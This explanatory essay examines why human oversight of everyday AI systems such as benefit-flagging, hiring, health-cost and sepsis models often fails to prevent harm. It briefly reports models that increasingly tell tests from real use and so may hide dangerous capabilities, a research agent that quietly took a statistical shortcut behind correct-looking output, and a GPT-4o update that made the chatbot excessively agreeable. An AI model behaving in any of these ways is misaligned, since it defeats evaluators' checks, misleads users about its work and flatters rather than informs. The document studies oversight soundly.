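# Foreseeing and preventing harm from AI in everyday life when human oversight is limited

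## What does it mean to oversee an AI system, and where does oversight run out?

An AI application is a product or service in which software makes or shapes a decision, an answer or an action. Hospitals use them to mark suspicious areas on scans, employers to sort job applicants, and public offices to select benefit claims for checking. Many people also ask chatbots questions, or let software agents make bookings, buy things and edit files for them. The usual safeguard is human oversight, which means that someone watches the system and steps in when it goes wrong.

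In *Keeping an Eye on AI*, Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) define oversight as a deliberate activity in which one or more people monitor a system's operation and output, and intervene to reduce risk. They judge its effectiveness by whether harm becomes less likely and less severe. To meet that standard, a person has to recognise a problem and have some means of acting on it, so merely sitting at a screen is not enough. In everyday uses of AI, the person who can recognise a problem is often not the one who can act on it.

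### Who knows what, and who can change what

The developer is the organisation that builds a system and can change it. The deployer, such as a hospital, employer, council or school, puts the system to use. An overseer is a person whose job is to watch the system or review its outputs, and to step in when needed. An affected person is someone the system makes decisions about, or someone its use can harm. One person can hold several of these roles. For example, a doctor may both use a diagnostic tool and oversee it.

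The European Union's AI Act divides the work along similar lines. Under one legal reading of the Act, the developer of a high-risk system determines what oversight it needs, and the deployer assigns people with the competence, training and authority to carry it out. Langer, Dachselt and colleagues include this reading in *Challenges of Human Oversight*, their report of a 2025 research seminar.

Gaube and colleagues work through the example of a tool that looks for bleeding in head scans. The radiologist sees one patient's scan beside the tool's probability score and can rewrite the report, but she cannot tell from that scan whether the tool is missing more bleeds than it did last year. A clinical safety officer who follows the trend can tell, but a committee decides whether to restrict the tool to certain patients, and the vendor does any retraining. The patient cannot see or change any of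 this.

Suppose an employer rents software that ranks job applicants, and a recruiter interviews the top twenty. The recruiter could move any name up the list but has no reason to open the 180th application. That applicant knows her own record better than anyone but never learns where she ranked. Adding a second overseer may not help much. When Gaube and colleagues documented the roles in a hiring case, they found a risk that responsibility would dissolve between the two people who formally held it.

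Someone at home who asks an agent to book a holiday is the user, the overseer and the person affected. In 2025, OpenAI told users of ChatGPT's agent mode that "you're always in control", and *The Oversight Fallacy* (Passi and Singh, 2026) starts from that promise. The user can stop the agent at any moment, but has little idea of how it turns a request into steps, and so of when to stop it. On a reading that Langer and colleagues record, the AI Act does not require private users to oversee the system at all.

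The knowledge gap is the difference between what people would need to know to foresee a harm and what they do know. The control gap is the difference between seeing that an output is wrong and being able to change or stop it. The safety officer who sees missed bleeds accumulate has closed much of the knowledge gap but still faces the control gap. The recruiter can re-rank any candidate but faces the knowledge gap, because they don't know which candidates to re-rank.

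A meeting may not fix this, even though the parties know a good deal between them. *The Ethical Knowledge Gap* (2026) argues that people often fail to act because no one person has the knowledge that would prompt them to, and not only because responsibility is divided. Bringing more people together is necessary but not sufficient. They also have to recognise that what they know matters ethically, and the organisation has to treat a remark from, say, a technician as more than a technical detail.

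### Collingridge's dilemma

The gaps also change over the life of a technology. In *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, wrote that while a technology is young and easy to change, nobody knows enough about its harmful effects to justify changing it. By the time the effects are plain, he wrote, "control has become costly and slow" (quoted in Genus and Stirling, *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*, 2018).

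Many effects of a technology do not exist until people adopt it widely and adjust their habits to it, so early study can find only some of them. That adoption also creates firms, offices and users with an interest in keeping the technology as it is.

*If Innovation in AI Systematically Violates Fundamental Rights* (2025) points out that Collingridge did not consider the dilemma insurmountable. He advised keeping several options open and preferring choices that are cheap to reverse. He called the expense of remedying a mistaken decision its "control cost". Software seems to have a low control cost, because a developer can send a corrected version to every customer overnight, while rebuilding a power station takes far longer. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (2024) lists what a developer might do after finding a flaw in a released model: bar some users, limit how often people can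 call on the model, remove a feature, forbid a particular use, or shut the model down. It is still unclear how feasible each of these is, but the owner of a badly sited reactor has far fewer options.

So rapid updates weaken the dilemma by making control easier, but they help less with knowledge and can set it back. Developers routinely update deployed models to keep them working, and Ferrario and Hatherley (2026) point out in *Update Opacity* that users may then be unable to understand why the same input gives a different output. A radiologist who has spent a year learning which shadows the tool mistakes for blood may have to start again after an update, even one that improved the tool on average.

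A developer's ability to update a system easily also doesn't help a deployer or an affected person who cannot order the update. Once people depend on the system, even the developer has less freedom to change it. *The Systemic Environmental Risks of Artificial Intelligence* (2025), an expert assessment, describes how past choices make later ones harder until, in the strict case, called lock-in, the alternatives are effectively out of reach. The assessment mostly covers physical infrastructure and supply chains, but it also mentions cognitive and institutional lock-in. As an example of the institutional kind, an office might let go the staff who checked claims by hand and redesign its forms around the model's inputs. It could still switch the model off in a minute, but nobody would be left to do the work, so the main difficulty would be rebuilding the organisation rather than changing the software.

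Past cases refute the bleakest version of the dilemma. *Social Control of Technological Risks*, an article in the UCLA Law Review, treats knowledge and control as separate conditions and examines how they combined in those cases. Industrial democracies brought many pollutants under control because the substances and their effects were familiar even when the factories were new. In civil aviation, the possible accidents were hard to calculate, but a fairly small number of competent operators built in redundant safeguards, and hardly anyone opposed strict rules. The article finds risks harder to manage when harm depends on how people respond to a technology, or when the technology itself is diffuse and poorly defined, a group in which it includes artificial intelligence. Everyday AI applications seem hard to manage for both reasons. They also lack aviation's small group of expert operators,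 since a small council and a large hospital may both buy a model but have very different abilities to monitor it.

### Three layers and four conditions

No single reviewer can see everything that matters in a system, so Gaube and colleagues divide oversight into at least three layers. Real-time oversight deals with single outputs. For example, a radiologist may correct an error in one patient's AI-written report before it can hurt anyone. She is using an override, the power to replace a system's output with one's own decision.

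Systemic oversight deals with behaviour across many cases, often over days or weeks. A system designer might check many scans for drift, which is a change over time in the data, the system or its surroundings that alters how well the system works. The designer might then retrain the model, but the remedy can also be to change the task or the way people do it. Unequal treatment of different groups is largely a matter for this layer, because a single decision rarely reveals a pattern.

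Compliance oversight enforces legal and contractual duties. In the example that Gaube and colleagues give, a hospital's compliance officer uses reports from patients to require retraining. (They define this layer as working in real time, which fits their own example rather badly.)

The layers are useful only if information passes between them. A radiologist can correct the same mistake every day, but the tool will keep making it unless her reports reach someone who can change the tool. Gaube and colleagues tried their template for documenting all this on hiring, air traffic control, automated insulin delivery and medical diagnosis, and it revealed unclear responsibilities and hidden dependencies. The trial tested whether the template is workable, so it doesn't show whether organisations that use it cause less harm.

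Passi and Singh, writing for the research institute Data & Society, instead name four conditions a person needs in order to oversee anything. Knowledge means understanding well enough what the system can do and how it tends to fail. Observation means seeing enough of what it is doing, including the intermediate steps. Control means being able to direct and limit its behaviour, for example by restricting which files it can access. Timely intervention means stepping in before an error spreads. If any one of these conditions is missing, the other three lose most of their value.

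Their plainest example is a pause button, which does not help a user who cannot tell what the agent has done or when to press it. In a second example, from a computational biology laboratory where they did fieldwork, researchers asked an agent to compare how fast a group of fruit flies moved with a light on and with it off. The agent used one fly's data to represent the whole group, and by luck its answer fell within the permitted margin. The scientists knew the proper method and could have rerun the analysis at any time, but because the output file looked correct, they could not see the error until they examined how the agent had worked.

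The other conditions fail in equally ordinary ways. A radiologist may see every score and be able to override any of them, but if she has never heard that the tool does badly on patients with a certain implant, she has no reason to doubt their scores. A clerk may know that a decision is wrong, understand why, and have a week to correct it, but be unable to do so because the software accepts no other answer. As an example of too little time, *Limits of Safe AI Deployment* (Manheim and Homewood, 2025) mentions the control of a car's fuel injection, which runs too fast for a person to correct, however well that person understands it.

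In the agent systems that Passi and Singh observed, developers mostly provided ways to intervene, sometimes with controls, and neglected knowledge and observation. One reason is that a confirmation prompt is easier to build than a usable account of what an agent has done. Their evidence comes mainly from agents in scientific work, so hospitals and councils may not have the same imbalance. But Langer and colleagues arrive at a very similar list from a different starting point. They say an overseer needs sufficient control over the system and its effects, access to the relevant knowledge, and intentions that fit the role.

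Intentions also matter, because a reviewer may meet all four of Passi and Singh's conditions and still have a productivity target that rewards quick approval. Another problem is automation bias, the tendency to follow a machine's output even when other available information contradicts it.

Manheim and Homewood distinguish control from oversight more sharply than other writers tend to. They define control as acting before or during operation to prevent a failure. Oversight sets policy, or finds and repairs failures, and it can prevent a failure only by triggering some form of control. They warn of arrangements in which a person's role is to approve what a computer has already worked out, in a process not designed to respect that person's judgement. When such a system does harm, the approver is a convenient person to blame. The researcher M. C. Elish called people in this position "moral crumple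 zones", after the part of a car that absorbs the impact in a crash.

### Fixed rules and learned models

Some of the most instructive cases of harm involve no machine learning, only software that applies fixed rules people wrote, such as an Australian tool for assessing older people's care needs. These cases are still relevant to learned systems, because neither gap depends on where a rule came from. A clerk who cannot change an output is in the same position whether an official chose the formula or an algorithm fitted it to past data. Manheim and Homewood describe a production line with human quality control, which they say could use simple automation or AI. Two speakers at the seminar that Langer and colleagues report went further, arguing from older research on imperfect automation that many of the "new" problems of overseeing AI are not so new.

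The comparison is limited because anyone with access to a fixed rule can read it and work out what it will do in a given case. An institution that missed a fault in a rule it could have read has little reason to be confident about a model whose workings nobody there can read. But catching such a fault would not show that the institution could oversee the model. Fixed-rule cases also offer little evidence about models that behave differently after retraining.

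### An invented benefits office

A hypothetical office handles 50,000 claims a year and pays too much on 1,000 of them, or 2%. A model flags 2,500 claims for checking, of which 700 involve an overpayment. The other 1,800 are wrong flags, which are cases that a system marks as a problem when they are not.

| | Overpayment | No overpayment | Total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Flagged | 700 | 1,800 | 2,500 |
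| Not flagged | 300 | 47,200 | 47,500 |
| Total | 1,000 | 49,000 | 50,000 |

The model does much better than chance. A flagged claim has a 28% chance of involving an overpayment (700 out of 2,500), fourteen times the 2% chance for a claim picked at random. The model also finds 70% of all overpayments. Yet 72% of its flags are wrong, because correct claims outnumber overpayments by 49 to 1. The model flags fewer than 4% of the correct claims, but that still amounts to 1,800 claims.

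Each party sees a different part of the table. A caseworker who reviews flags opens only files from the top row, so however carefully she reads them, she will never find the 300 overpayments that the model missed. A wrongly flagged claimant may know that the claim is correct but not know that a model flagged it or have any way to remove the flag. The developer could change how readily the model flags claims, but it learns how many flags were wrong only if the office records the results of its checks and sends them back.

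## Why is harm from an AI system hard to foresee?

When the benefits office switches its model on, the staff have the vendor's accuracy figures, perhaps the results of a short trial, and their own guesses about what could go wrong. Nobody has the table above yet. The staff's guesses can be wrong for several unrelated reasons, and addressing one often does nothing for the others.

### No complete specification

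When software follows fixed rules, a tester can compare each result with what the rules require. Developers instead train a model by adjusting it until its outputs match a set of examples well on average, and nobody specifies the correct output for cases unlike those examples. A tester can measure the model's accuracy on examples held back from training, but she can't show that it is correct in general, because nobody has fully defined what counts as correct.

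Dobbe (2022) points out in *System Safety and Artificial Intelligence* that training combines many different dangerous situations into a single number, which the developer tries to raise or lower. Improving that number makes bad outputs less likely but doesn't rule any out. Dobbe draws on the work of Nancy Leveson, a pioneer in the safety of software-controlled systems, and recommends starting from the states that the whole system, including its staff, must never reach. The benefits office, for example, might require that no payment stops until a person has checked the flag. The office can enforce that rule without understanding the model, but only if somebody thinks of it beforehand.

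Harm is harder to foresee when a system has more uses. A flagging model has one task, but a chatbot that an office buys to draft letters will also answer questions about tax. In *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*, Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026) note that what such a system can do depends on its prompts and the tools and other software connected to it. They consider existing frameworks for anticipating misuse immature and say that most organisations do not list misuse scenarios systematically.

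Users also cannot predict what a general-purpose system will do well from what they have seen it do. When a human colleague succeeds at a hard task, that is good evidence that they can do an easier one. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes leading systems that answer expert-level mathematics questions but struggle to count the objects in a picture. It also reports that models now more often distinguish a test from real use, so a test may miss a dangerous capability. This problem concerns the most capable general-purpose models and has little bearing on software that sorts benefit claims.

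### A proxy in place of the thing that matters

A model that does exactly what its developer trained it to do can still cause harm if the training target was wrong. Developers often cannot measure what they care about, so they use a proxy, a measurable quantity that stands in for it. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) showed how much damage a sensible-looking proxy can do.

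Many US health systems run programmes that give patients with complex illnesses extra help, such as dedicated nurses and additional appointments. Places are expensive, so the health systems use software to pick out the patients with the greatest needs. By industry estimates, they apply such tools to roughly 200 million people a year. The researchers studied one widely used commercial algorithm at a large academic hospital, with records from 2013 to 2015 for 6,079 patients who identified as Black and 43,539 who identified as White. They had access that outsiders rarely get to the algorithm's inputs, scores and training target. They could also link the scores to diagnoses, laboratory results and bills.

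The hospital automatically identified patients for the programme if their risk score was above the 97th percentile. At that score, Black patients had 4.8 chronic conditions on average and White patients 3.8. Black patients also had more severe high blood pressure, diabetes, kidney failure and anaemia than White patients with the same score. The algorithm did not use race as an input.

This happened because the algorithm predicted how much a patient's care would cost in the following year. Cost seemed a reasonable measure of need, since sick people cost more on average and insurers record costs carefully. But among patients with the same number of chronic illnesses, care for Black patients cost $1,801 a year less. Everyone in the sample had insurance, so a lack of cover does not explain the difference. The researchers point instead to other obstacles, such as transport and time off work, and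 to distrust of the health system and unequal treatment by doctors. Even an accurate forecast of cost would therefore understate how ill Black patients were.

An ordinary accuracy test would not have revealed this. At the median score, Black patients went on to have costs of $5,147 and White patients $4,995, so a comparison of predictions with actual costs would have found them about equally accurate for both groups. This was the usual check, and the Society of Actuaries used it when it evaluated ten widely used algorithms, including this one.

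To estimate the size of the bias, the researchers simulated replacing healthier White patients just above the threshold with sicker Black patients below it, until the patients at the margin were equally ill. This raised the Black share of the automatically selected group from 17.7% to 46.5%, though no working algorithm produced the second figure. When the researchers trained new models on the hospital's data, the top group was 14.1% Black under a model that predicted cost and 26.7% Black under one that predicted active chronic conditions. Changing the target had little other downside. The top group's share of all spending fell from 16.5% to 12.1%, while its share of all active chronic conditions rose from 10.5% to 14.8%.

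A count of chronic conditions is also a proxy, because someone who rarely sees a doctor receives fewer diagnoses. If Black patients had less access to care, the count may understate the gap.

After their analysis, the researchers contacted the manufacturer, which repeated the work on its own national data for 3,695,943 patients. It found that Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than White patients with the same scores. Together they tried a new target that combined predicted health with predicted cost, which cut the excess by 84%, to 7,758. They then began an unpaid collaboration to build the change into a later version. The 84% describes a gap in the scores, so we can't tell from it how many more patients got a nurse.

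### Results that do not travel

A model with a well-chosen prediction target can still perform poorly in a new setting. Sepsis, a reaction to infection that damages the organs, is a leading cause of death in US hospitals, and early treatment saves lives. In 2018 Epic Systems, which sells electronic health record software, released a model that scores each patient's risk of sepsis every 15 minutes. Hundreds of US hospitals adopted it.

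Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021), in *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested the model on 38,455 hospital stays by 27,697 patients at the University of Michigan's health system. Sepsis occurred in 2,552 of the stays (7%). The researchers measured discrimination by the area under the curve (AUC), the chance that the model gives a randomly chosen patient who develops sepsis a higher score than a randomly chosen patient who does not. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect ranking gives 1. The model's AUC was 0.63, which the researchers called substantially worse than its developer had reported.

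Michigan Medicine set its alert threshold within the range Epic suggested, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Epic's widely used sepsis prediction model falls short among Michigan Medicine patients*. At that setting, Epic's model missed 1,709 of the 2,552 sepsis cases (67%) and raised alerts on 6,971 hospital stays (18%). Only about one in eight of the stays with alerts involved sepsis. The model also added little to what clinicians already knew, since it identified just 183 patients with sepsis who had not received timely antibiotics.

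Epic and the Michigan researchers disagreed partly about the proxy for sepsis, so the change of hospital may not explain the whole shortfall. One of the researchers said in the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* that Epic's analysis was not wrong, but that it defined sepsis by billing codes, which his team thought too imprecise to be useful to a health system or its patients.

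Later work separates the two effects better. Epic released a second version in 2022 that uses a different statistical method and that hospitals can tune on their own past patients. In *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026) ran both versions on 227,091 patient visits at four US health systems, using one definition of sepsis. The first version's AUC still varied considerably from place to place, from 0.65 to 0.84. The second version did better at every site.

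Two other evaluations ran the second version without showing its scores to clinicians. In *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026) tested a locally trained copy on 198,494 visits at Mass General Brigham, a Massachusetts hospital group. In the preprint *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026) tested an untuned copy on 31,951 hospitalisations at Tufts Medicine, also in Massachusetts.

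| Version and place | Evaluation | AUC per visit | Sepsis cases caught | Flagged visits with sepsis |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|
| First, Michigan | Wong and colleagues, 2021 | 0.63 | 33% | 12% |
| First, four health systems | Wong and colleagues, 2026 | 0.65–0.84 | 60% | 7–14% |
| Second, same four systems | Wong and colleagues, 2026 | 0.82–0.92 | 60% | 13–26% |
| Second, Mass General Brigham | Dutta and colleagues | 0.89 | 82% | 11% |
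| Second, Tufts Medicine | Tuttle and colleagues | 0.86 | 62% | 14.5% |

The second version is clearly better, but most of its alerts are still false, and a hospital cannot simply copy another's alert threshold. To catch 60% of cases, Michigan needed a threshold of 14 and Emory Healthcare in Georgia needed 37, so Michigan would have caught fewer cases with Emory's threshold. The Michigan figures also exclude 30% of the sepsis cases there, because those patients met the criteria within an hour of arrival, before a blood count was available, and the model gives no reliable score without one. At Emory, about 10% of cases fell into this group. The speed of a hospital's laboratory therefore affects how many patients the model can help.

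A model's measured performance also depends on how researchers score it. At Mass General Brigham, the AUC ranged from 0.85 to 0.94 depending on which of three standard definitions of sepsis the researchers applied to the same patients. At Tufts, it was 0.86 when the researchers judged each hospital stay by its highest relevant score. When they judged each prediction by whether sepsis followed within eight hours, it fell to 0.62, with about 24 false alerts for every true one. The second method is closer to what nurses experience, because they have to respond to alerts as they come.

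The 2026 study of four health systems recommends silencing repeat alerts to spare staff. When Tuttle and colleagues simulated muting alerts for eight hours after each one, the AUC dropped to 0.53, barely better than guessing. Patients who later develop sepsis often trigger a false alert early on, and the mute then hides the later, correct one. This result comes from one hospital group and an untuned model, but it illustrates how a reasonable local adjustment can make a model that did well in a validation study perform poorly. None of these evaluations tested whether the second version saves lives.

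Performance can change even if a model ranks people equally well everywhere. Suppose a second benefits office buys the same model, but 1% of its 50,000 claims involve an overpayment, instead of 2%. The model still catches 70% of overpayments, or 350, and still flags 3.7% of correct claims, or about 1,818. A flag at the second office has a 16% chance of being right, compared with 28% at the first.

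### Rare harms and short trials

Trying the system locally first will reveal common problems, but it provides little information about rare ones.

Suppose the office tries its model on 1,000 claims and nobody wrongly loses a payment. Let p be the true chance of that harm on any one claim. If the claims are independent, the chance of seeing no harm in n claims is (1 − p)ⁿ. The upper 95% bound is the value of p at which a clean trial would have only a 5% chance of happening:

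(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so p ≈ 3/n, which is called the rule of three.

With 1,000 clean claims, the bound is 0.3%. At that rate, 150 people would wrongly lose a payment over a year's 50,000 claims. The true number may be far lower, or zero, because the rule gives only an upper bound. But if the true rate were 0.1%, or 50 people a year, a trial of this size would still be clean 37% of the time. To lower the bound to five people a year, the office would need 30,000 clean claims, which is more than half a year's work.

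The uncertainty is greater for small groups. If 20 of the 1,000 claimants have a legal guardian who handles their affairs, finding no harm among those 20 is compatible with a harm rate of about 14% among people like them. The rule also assumes that staff would notice every harm. If they would notice only half, the ceiling doubles to 300 people a year. And if all the claims came from one quiet month, they are not a fair sample of the year, and the ceiling may be too low.

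### Systems that change their own data

When people act on a model's predictions, they change the world it makes predictions about, but trials and validation studies treat that world as fixed.

In predictive policing, a well-known example, some police forces have used models to predict where crime will occur based on records the police themselves create. Dobbe, citing Lum and Isaac (2016), describes how officers make more arrests in neighbourhoods they already police heavily. Developers can then use those arrests to retrain the model or test a new one, and the results point back to the same neighbourhoods. He argues that adjusting the model for fairness cannot prevent this, because the bias enters through what officers do with its output.

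The same loop could form in the benefits office without anyone intending it. Suppose two districts each have 10,000 claims and a true overpayment rate of 2%. Last year the office happened to check 1,500 claims in the north and 500 in the south, and found 30 and 10 overpayments respectively. If the developer trains a model on these records and treats unchecked claims as correct, the north appears to have three times the south's rate. Following the model, the office assigns 1,500 of the next year's 2,000 checks to the north and again finds 30 and 10 overpayments, so each year's results seem to confirm the model. Dividing overpayments by checks would give 2% for both districts and reveal the mistake, but the developer may not know how the office chose its checks.

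In hospitals, a loop of this kind can make a model look more accurate than it is. The 2026 study of four health systems counted a patient as having sepsis only if clinicians had ordered a laboratory culture and given antibiotics. An alert may prompt a doctor to do both, and the record then makes the alert look correct. Wong and colleagues acknowledge the problem, but they found that recorded sepsis rates stayed in line with past rates at all four sites, which had already been using alerts from the first version. Silent trials avoid the loop, but they cannot show what staff would do with the alerts.

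### What the vendor tells the deployer

A deployer could anticipate some of these problems if it knew what target the developer chose, which people the training data covered and how the developer measured success, but often only the vendor knows these things. Obermeyer and colleagues observe that algorithms in large-scale use are typically proprietary, so outside researchers can document unequal results but have to guess at the cause.

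Dutta and colleagues note that full details of how Epic developed the second sepsis model are available to the vendor's customers. Less information is public. The 2026 study of four health systems gives Epic's own accuracy figures for the second version, an AUC of 0.83 to 0.86 at three sites, and cites a Microsoft Teams meeting with two people from the company as the source. Those figures turned out to be fair, since the independent results ranged from 0.82 to 0.92. But when a vendor keeps its evidence private, patients and outside researchers can't tell whether its claims are fair or inflated until somebody repeats the work.

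Developers of general-purpose models increasingly publish model cards and system cards, which set out intended uses and known limits. Ziosi and colleagues describe the adoption of these cards as uneven. A council also cannot learn from a card how the model will behave on the council's own letters.

What a deployer learns about a system can go out of date. The opaque updates that Ferrario and Hatherley describe are hardest to guard against when the software runs on the vendor's servers, because a change can reach everyone without any decision by the deployer. This happened in April 2025, when an update to OpenAI's GPT-4o made the chatbot excessively agreeable. When customers install the software themselves, old versions can stay in use after a better one is released. Nearly three years after Epic released a better version of its sepsis model, more than 100 health care organisations were still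 using the first version, and 95 were using the second.

### Unforeseen or ignored?

These difficulties could serve as an excuse. A sceptic might reply that many harms from AI systems were foreseeable, and that the people who could have prevented them did not make the effort.

The health-cost case gives the sceptic considerable support. Researchers had known for at least two decades that the US health system spends less on Black patients than on White patients with the same needs. The analysis required no new method, and the manufacturer, which held national data on costs and chronic conditions, could repeat it once outsiders showed it what to look for.

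In the manufacturer's defence, non-profit hospitals, academic groups and government agencies used cost in the same way, and there were many possible targets, each with its own faults. Once a harm is known, the question that would have revealed it looks obvious, but beforehand it was one of dozens. Still, this question was hardly obscure. Obermeyer and colleagues call the choice of target perhaps the most important decision in building a prediction algorithm, and anyone who uses spending to measure need has reason to ask which people have less spent on them.

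People tend to confuse three different failures, which are not knowing about a harm, not asking about it and not acting on it. Not knowing means that nobody could have found the harm with the data and methods of the time. To show this, an investigator would have to establish when the relevant data came into existence and whether a test available then would have detected the harm. For example, a harm that affects one claim in 10,000 and does not appear in a 1,000-claim trial clearly counts as not knowing.

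Not asking means failing to look for an answer that was within reach. The evidence would be a test plan that left out the crucial comparison, at an organisation that already had the data for it or could have got them cheaply. The health-cost algorithm seems to be an example, as do hospitals that install a sepsis model without checking it on their own patients, which Wong and colleagues (2026) describe as common.

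Not acting means that someone with the power to change or stop the system received a warning and left it running. Dated complaints, test results and meeting minutes can show that someone received a warning, but an investigator also has to check who had the power to act on it. A caseworker who reports a fault but cannot switch the model off faces the control gap, and whoever received her report is responsible for the failure to act.

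A single harm can move from one category to another. The office could not have known about its one-in-10,000 error on the first day. After several claimants have complained about the same thing, it has reason to ask about it, and once a manager has read the complaints and confirmed the pattern, the office can no longer use ignorance as a defence.

The number of organisations still running Epic's first sepsis model in August 2025, four years after the Michigan results, suggests a failure to act but does not prove one. The first version reached an AUC of 0.84 at one of the four health systems in the 2026 study, so a hospital might have tested it, found it adequate and reasonably kept it. The hospital's own files would show whether this happened. Keeping the model after a decent local result would be an informed choice, while keeping it after a poor one would be a failure to act. If the files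 contain no test, the hospital probably never checked how well the model worked there.

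## Why do people assigned to check an AI system miss its errors?

The benefits office can't foresee every mistake its model will make, so it has caseworkers check each flag before anyone contacts the claimant. This check protects claimants only from the wrong flags that caseworkers recognise.

Of the 2,500 claims that the model flags in a year, 1,800 contain no overpayment. If caseworkers reject 20% of these wrong flags, the office still wrongly pursues 1,440 people. If they reject 60%, it wrongly pursues 720. Without any review, 28% of the people the office pursues were overpaid. If caseworkers let all 700 correct flags through, the weaker review raises that share to 33% (700 of 2,140) and the stronger one raises it to 49% (700 of 1,420). Even if caseworkers catch most of the wrong flags, then, the office pursues slightly more people who owe nothing than people who owe something.

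Careful review also takes a lot of staff time. At 45 minutes a file, 2,500 flags take 1,875 hours, which is more than one full-time employee works in a year. At five minutes a file, they take 208 hours, or between five and six weeks. But in five minutes a caseworker can only read the model's summary of a claim, not telephone an employer or track down the payslip that would clear the claimant. A manager sees the time saved at once but may not see the resulting errors, because a wrongly approved flag looks just like a rightly approved one until the claimant complains.

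Some agencies also make it slower to disagree with the software than to agree. *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (Green, 2022) notes that some require a written justification and a supervisor's approval for every override. This rule may prevent careless overrides, but it also gives a caseworker who is behind on her files a reason to approve a doubtful flag.

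### The work that automation leaves over

The argument that better automation makes the remaining human task harder goes back to Lisanne Bainbridge's *Ironies of Automation* (1983). Bainbridge, a psychologist at University College London, wrote mainly about industrial plants where a computer runs the process and an operator watches it. Designers who think the operator is unreliable automate whatever they can. This leaves the operator with the tasks the designers could not work out how to automate, and the job of noticing when the computer has failed and taking over.

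Taking over from a computer is hard because the operator is out of practice. Fine physical skills fade without use, and people struggle to recall knowledge they seldom need. The operator also lacks a feel for what the plant is doing at that moment. Bainbridge observed that manual operators might arrive a quarter to half an hour before their shift to get that feel. And since the operator usually has to take over when something has gone wrong, the task requires more skill than normal operation.

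It is also hard to notice when an automated system fails. Bainbridge cited vigilance studies in which even highly motivated people could not keep watching a display for more than about half an hour when very little happened on it. Having operators keep a log does not solve this, because people can write down numbers without noticing what they are.

Bainbridge argued that operators are given "an impossible task" when they must check a computer that was installed because it makes better decisions than they do. They have no basis for deciding which of its decisions to accept.

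The paper draws its argument from industrial experience and earlier research, and not all of it applies to an office. A caseworker checking flags often finds errors, since 72% of the flags are wrong. The vigilance problem arises with the claims that the model did not flag. Only 300 of those 47,500 claims, or one in 158, contain an overpayment, so a caseworker who spent 45 minutes on each would need about 119 hours, on average, to find one.

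An improved model would create the same problem among the flagged claims. Suppose the developer cut the wrong flags from 1,800 to 70 and the model still found 700 overpayments. Only one flag in 11 would then be wrong. Far fewer people would be at risk, but each might face a reviewer who had just approved ten correct flags and expected the next one to be correct too.

When Bainbridge calls the operator's task impossible, she also assumes that the operator has only the information the computer has. A caseworker who speaks to the claimant may learn something that was never in the data, and she can use it without being better than the model at statistics.

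### Following wrong advice

Automation bias takes two forms, which Green calls omission and commission. In an omission error, a person fails to act because the system raised no alarm, such as when a caseworker ignores an odd-looking claim because the model did not flag it. In a commission error, a person follows wrong advice despite evidence against it. The caseworker might accept the model's flag for undeclared income even though a letter in the file explains the payment.

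Early evidence came from aviation. *The oversight paradox*, a 2026 World Economic Forum opinion piece, describes flight-simulator studies in which professional pilots overlooked problems that the automation had missed, or followed its faulty prompts. They made these errors around 55% of the time, even when the information they needed to catch the fault was in front of them.

Doctors can make the same mistake with a chatbot. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (Qazi et al., 2025) describes a randomised trial with 44 physicians in Pakistan who had all taken a 20-hour course in using AI. Each physician worked through six written cases and could consult advice from ChatGPT. One group received sound advice on every case, while the other received advice with deliberate errors in three cases. Diagnostic accuracy averaged 84.9% in the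 first group and 73.3% in the second.

The difference was nearly 12 percentage points across all six cases, or about 23 points on the three altered cases if the whole loss came from those. Both groups had AI advice, so the trial compares good advice with bad and doesn't show whether the physicians would have done better without any. The trial was also small, and a doctor with a real patient can ask another question or order a test.

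Biased advice is harder to spot than a wrong diagnosis because each recommendation can look reasonable on its own. In the University of Washington study *No Thoughts Just AI* (Wilson, Sim and colleagues, 2025), 528 people chose between job applicants for 16 occupations. The researchers matched the main candidates on quality and signalled race through names and membership of affinity groups. They simulated the AI's recommendations so they could control how strongly it favoured one race.

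Participants in one study chose candidates of different races at equal rates when they worked without AI or when its recommendations favoured no group. When the AI's recommendations favoured a group, participants favoured the same group in up to 90% of cases. Some could still be influenced even when they thought the recommendations were poor or unimportant.

The participants were not making real appointments, and the study's design gave them little reason to resist the recommendations. When two applicants are equally good, using a recommendation to break the tie does not lower the quality of the hire. The harm becomes visible only when someone looks at many such choices together, which a recruiter filling one vacancy does not do.

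*The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination* (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, 2025) describes a larger experiment, conducted for the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, with 1,400 professionals who worked in human resources or banking in Italy and Germany. Participants made hiring or lending decisions with recommendations from either an AI that discriminated or one programmed to be fair. They were equally likely to follow either AI, so their oversight did not prevent discrimination when the AI discriminated.

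With the fair AI, participants' decisions were less biased by gender, although their own prejudices still had an effect. In this experiment, changing the recommendations reduced bias that the reviewers had not corrected. In interviews afterwards, participants said they put their company's interests ahead of fairness. This suggests that failing to notice bias was only part of the problem, since a reviewer with that priority may notice a pattern and still not think it her job to correct it.

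### Checks that begin with the machine's answer

A second check adds little if the second person starts from the first one's conclusion. Suppose the benefits office requires a caseworker and a supervisor to approve each flag, and each, working alone, would let through 40% of the wrong flags. If their mistakes are unrelated, 16% of wrong flags get past both, which leaves 288 people wrongly pursued. If the supervisor just accepts the caseworker's approval, the number is 720, the same as with one reviewer. Most pairs probably fall between these figures, because the same files are likely to mislead both reviewers, even careful ones.

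Police use of facial recognition provides evidence of this from outside the laboratory. An officer submits a picture of an unknown suspect, and the software searches a database for similar faces, so even an innocent person it finds may look very much like the suspect.

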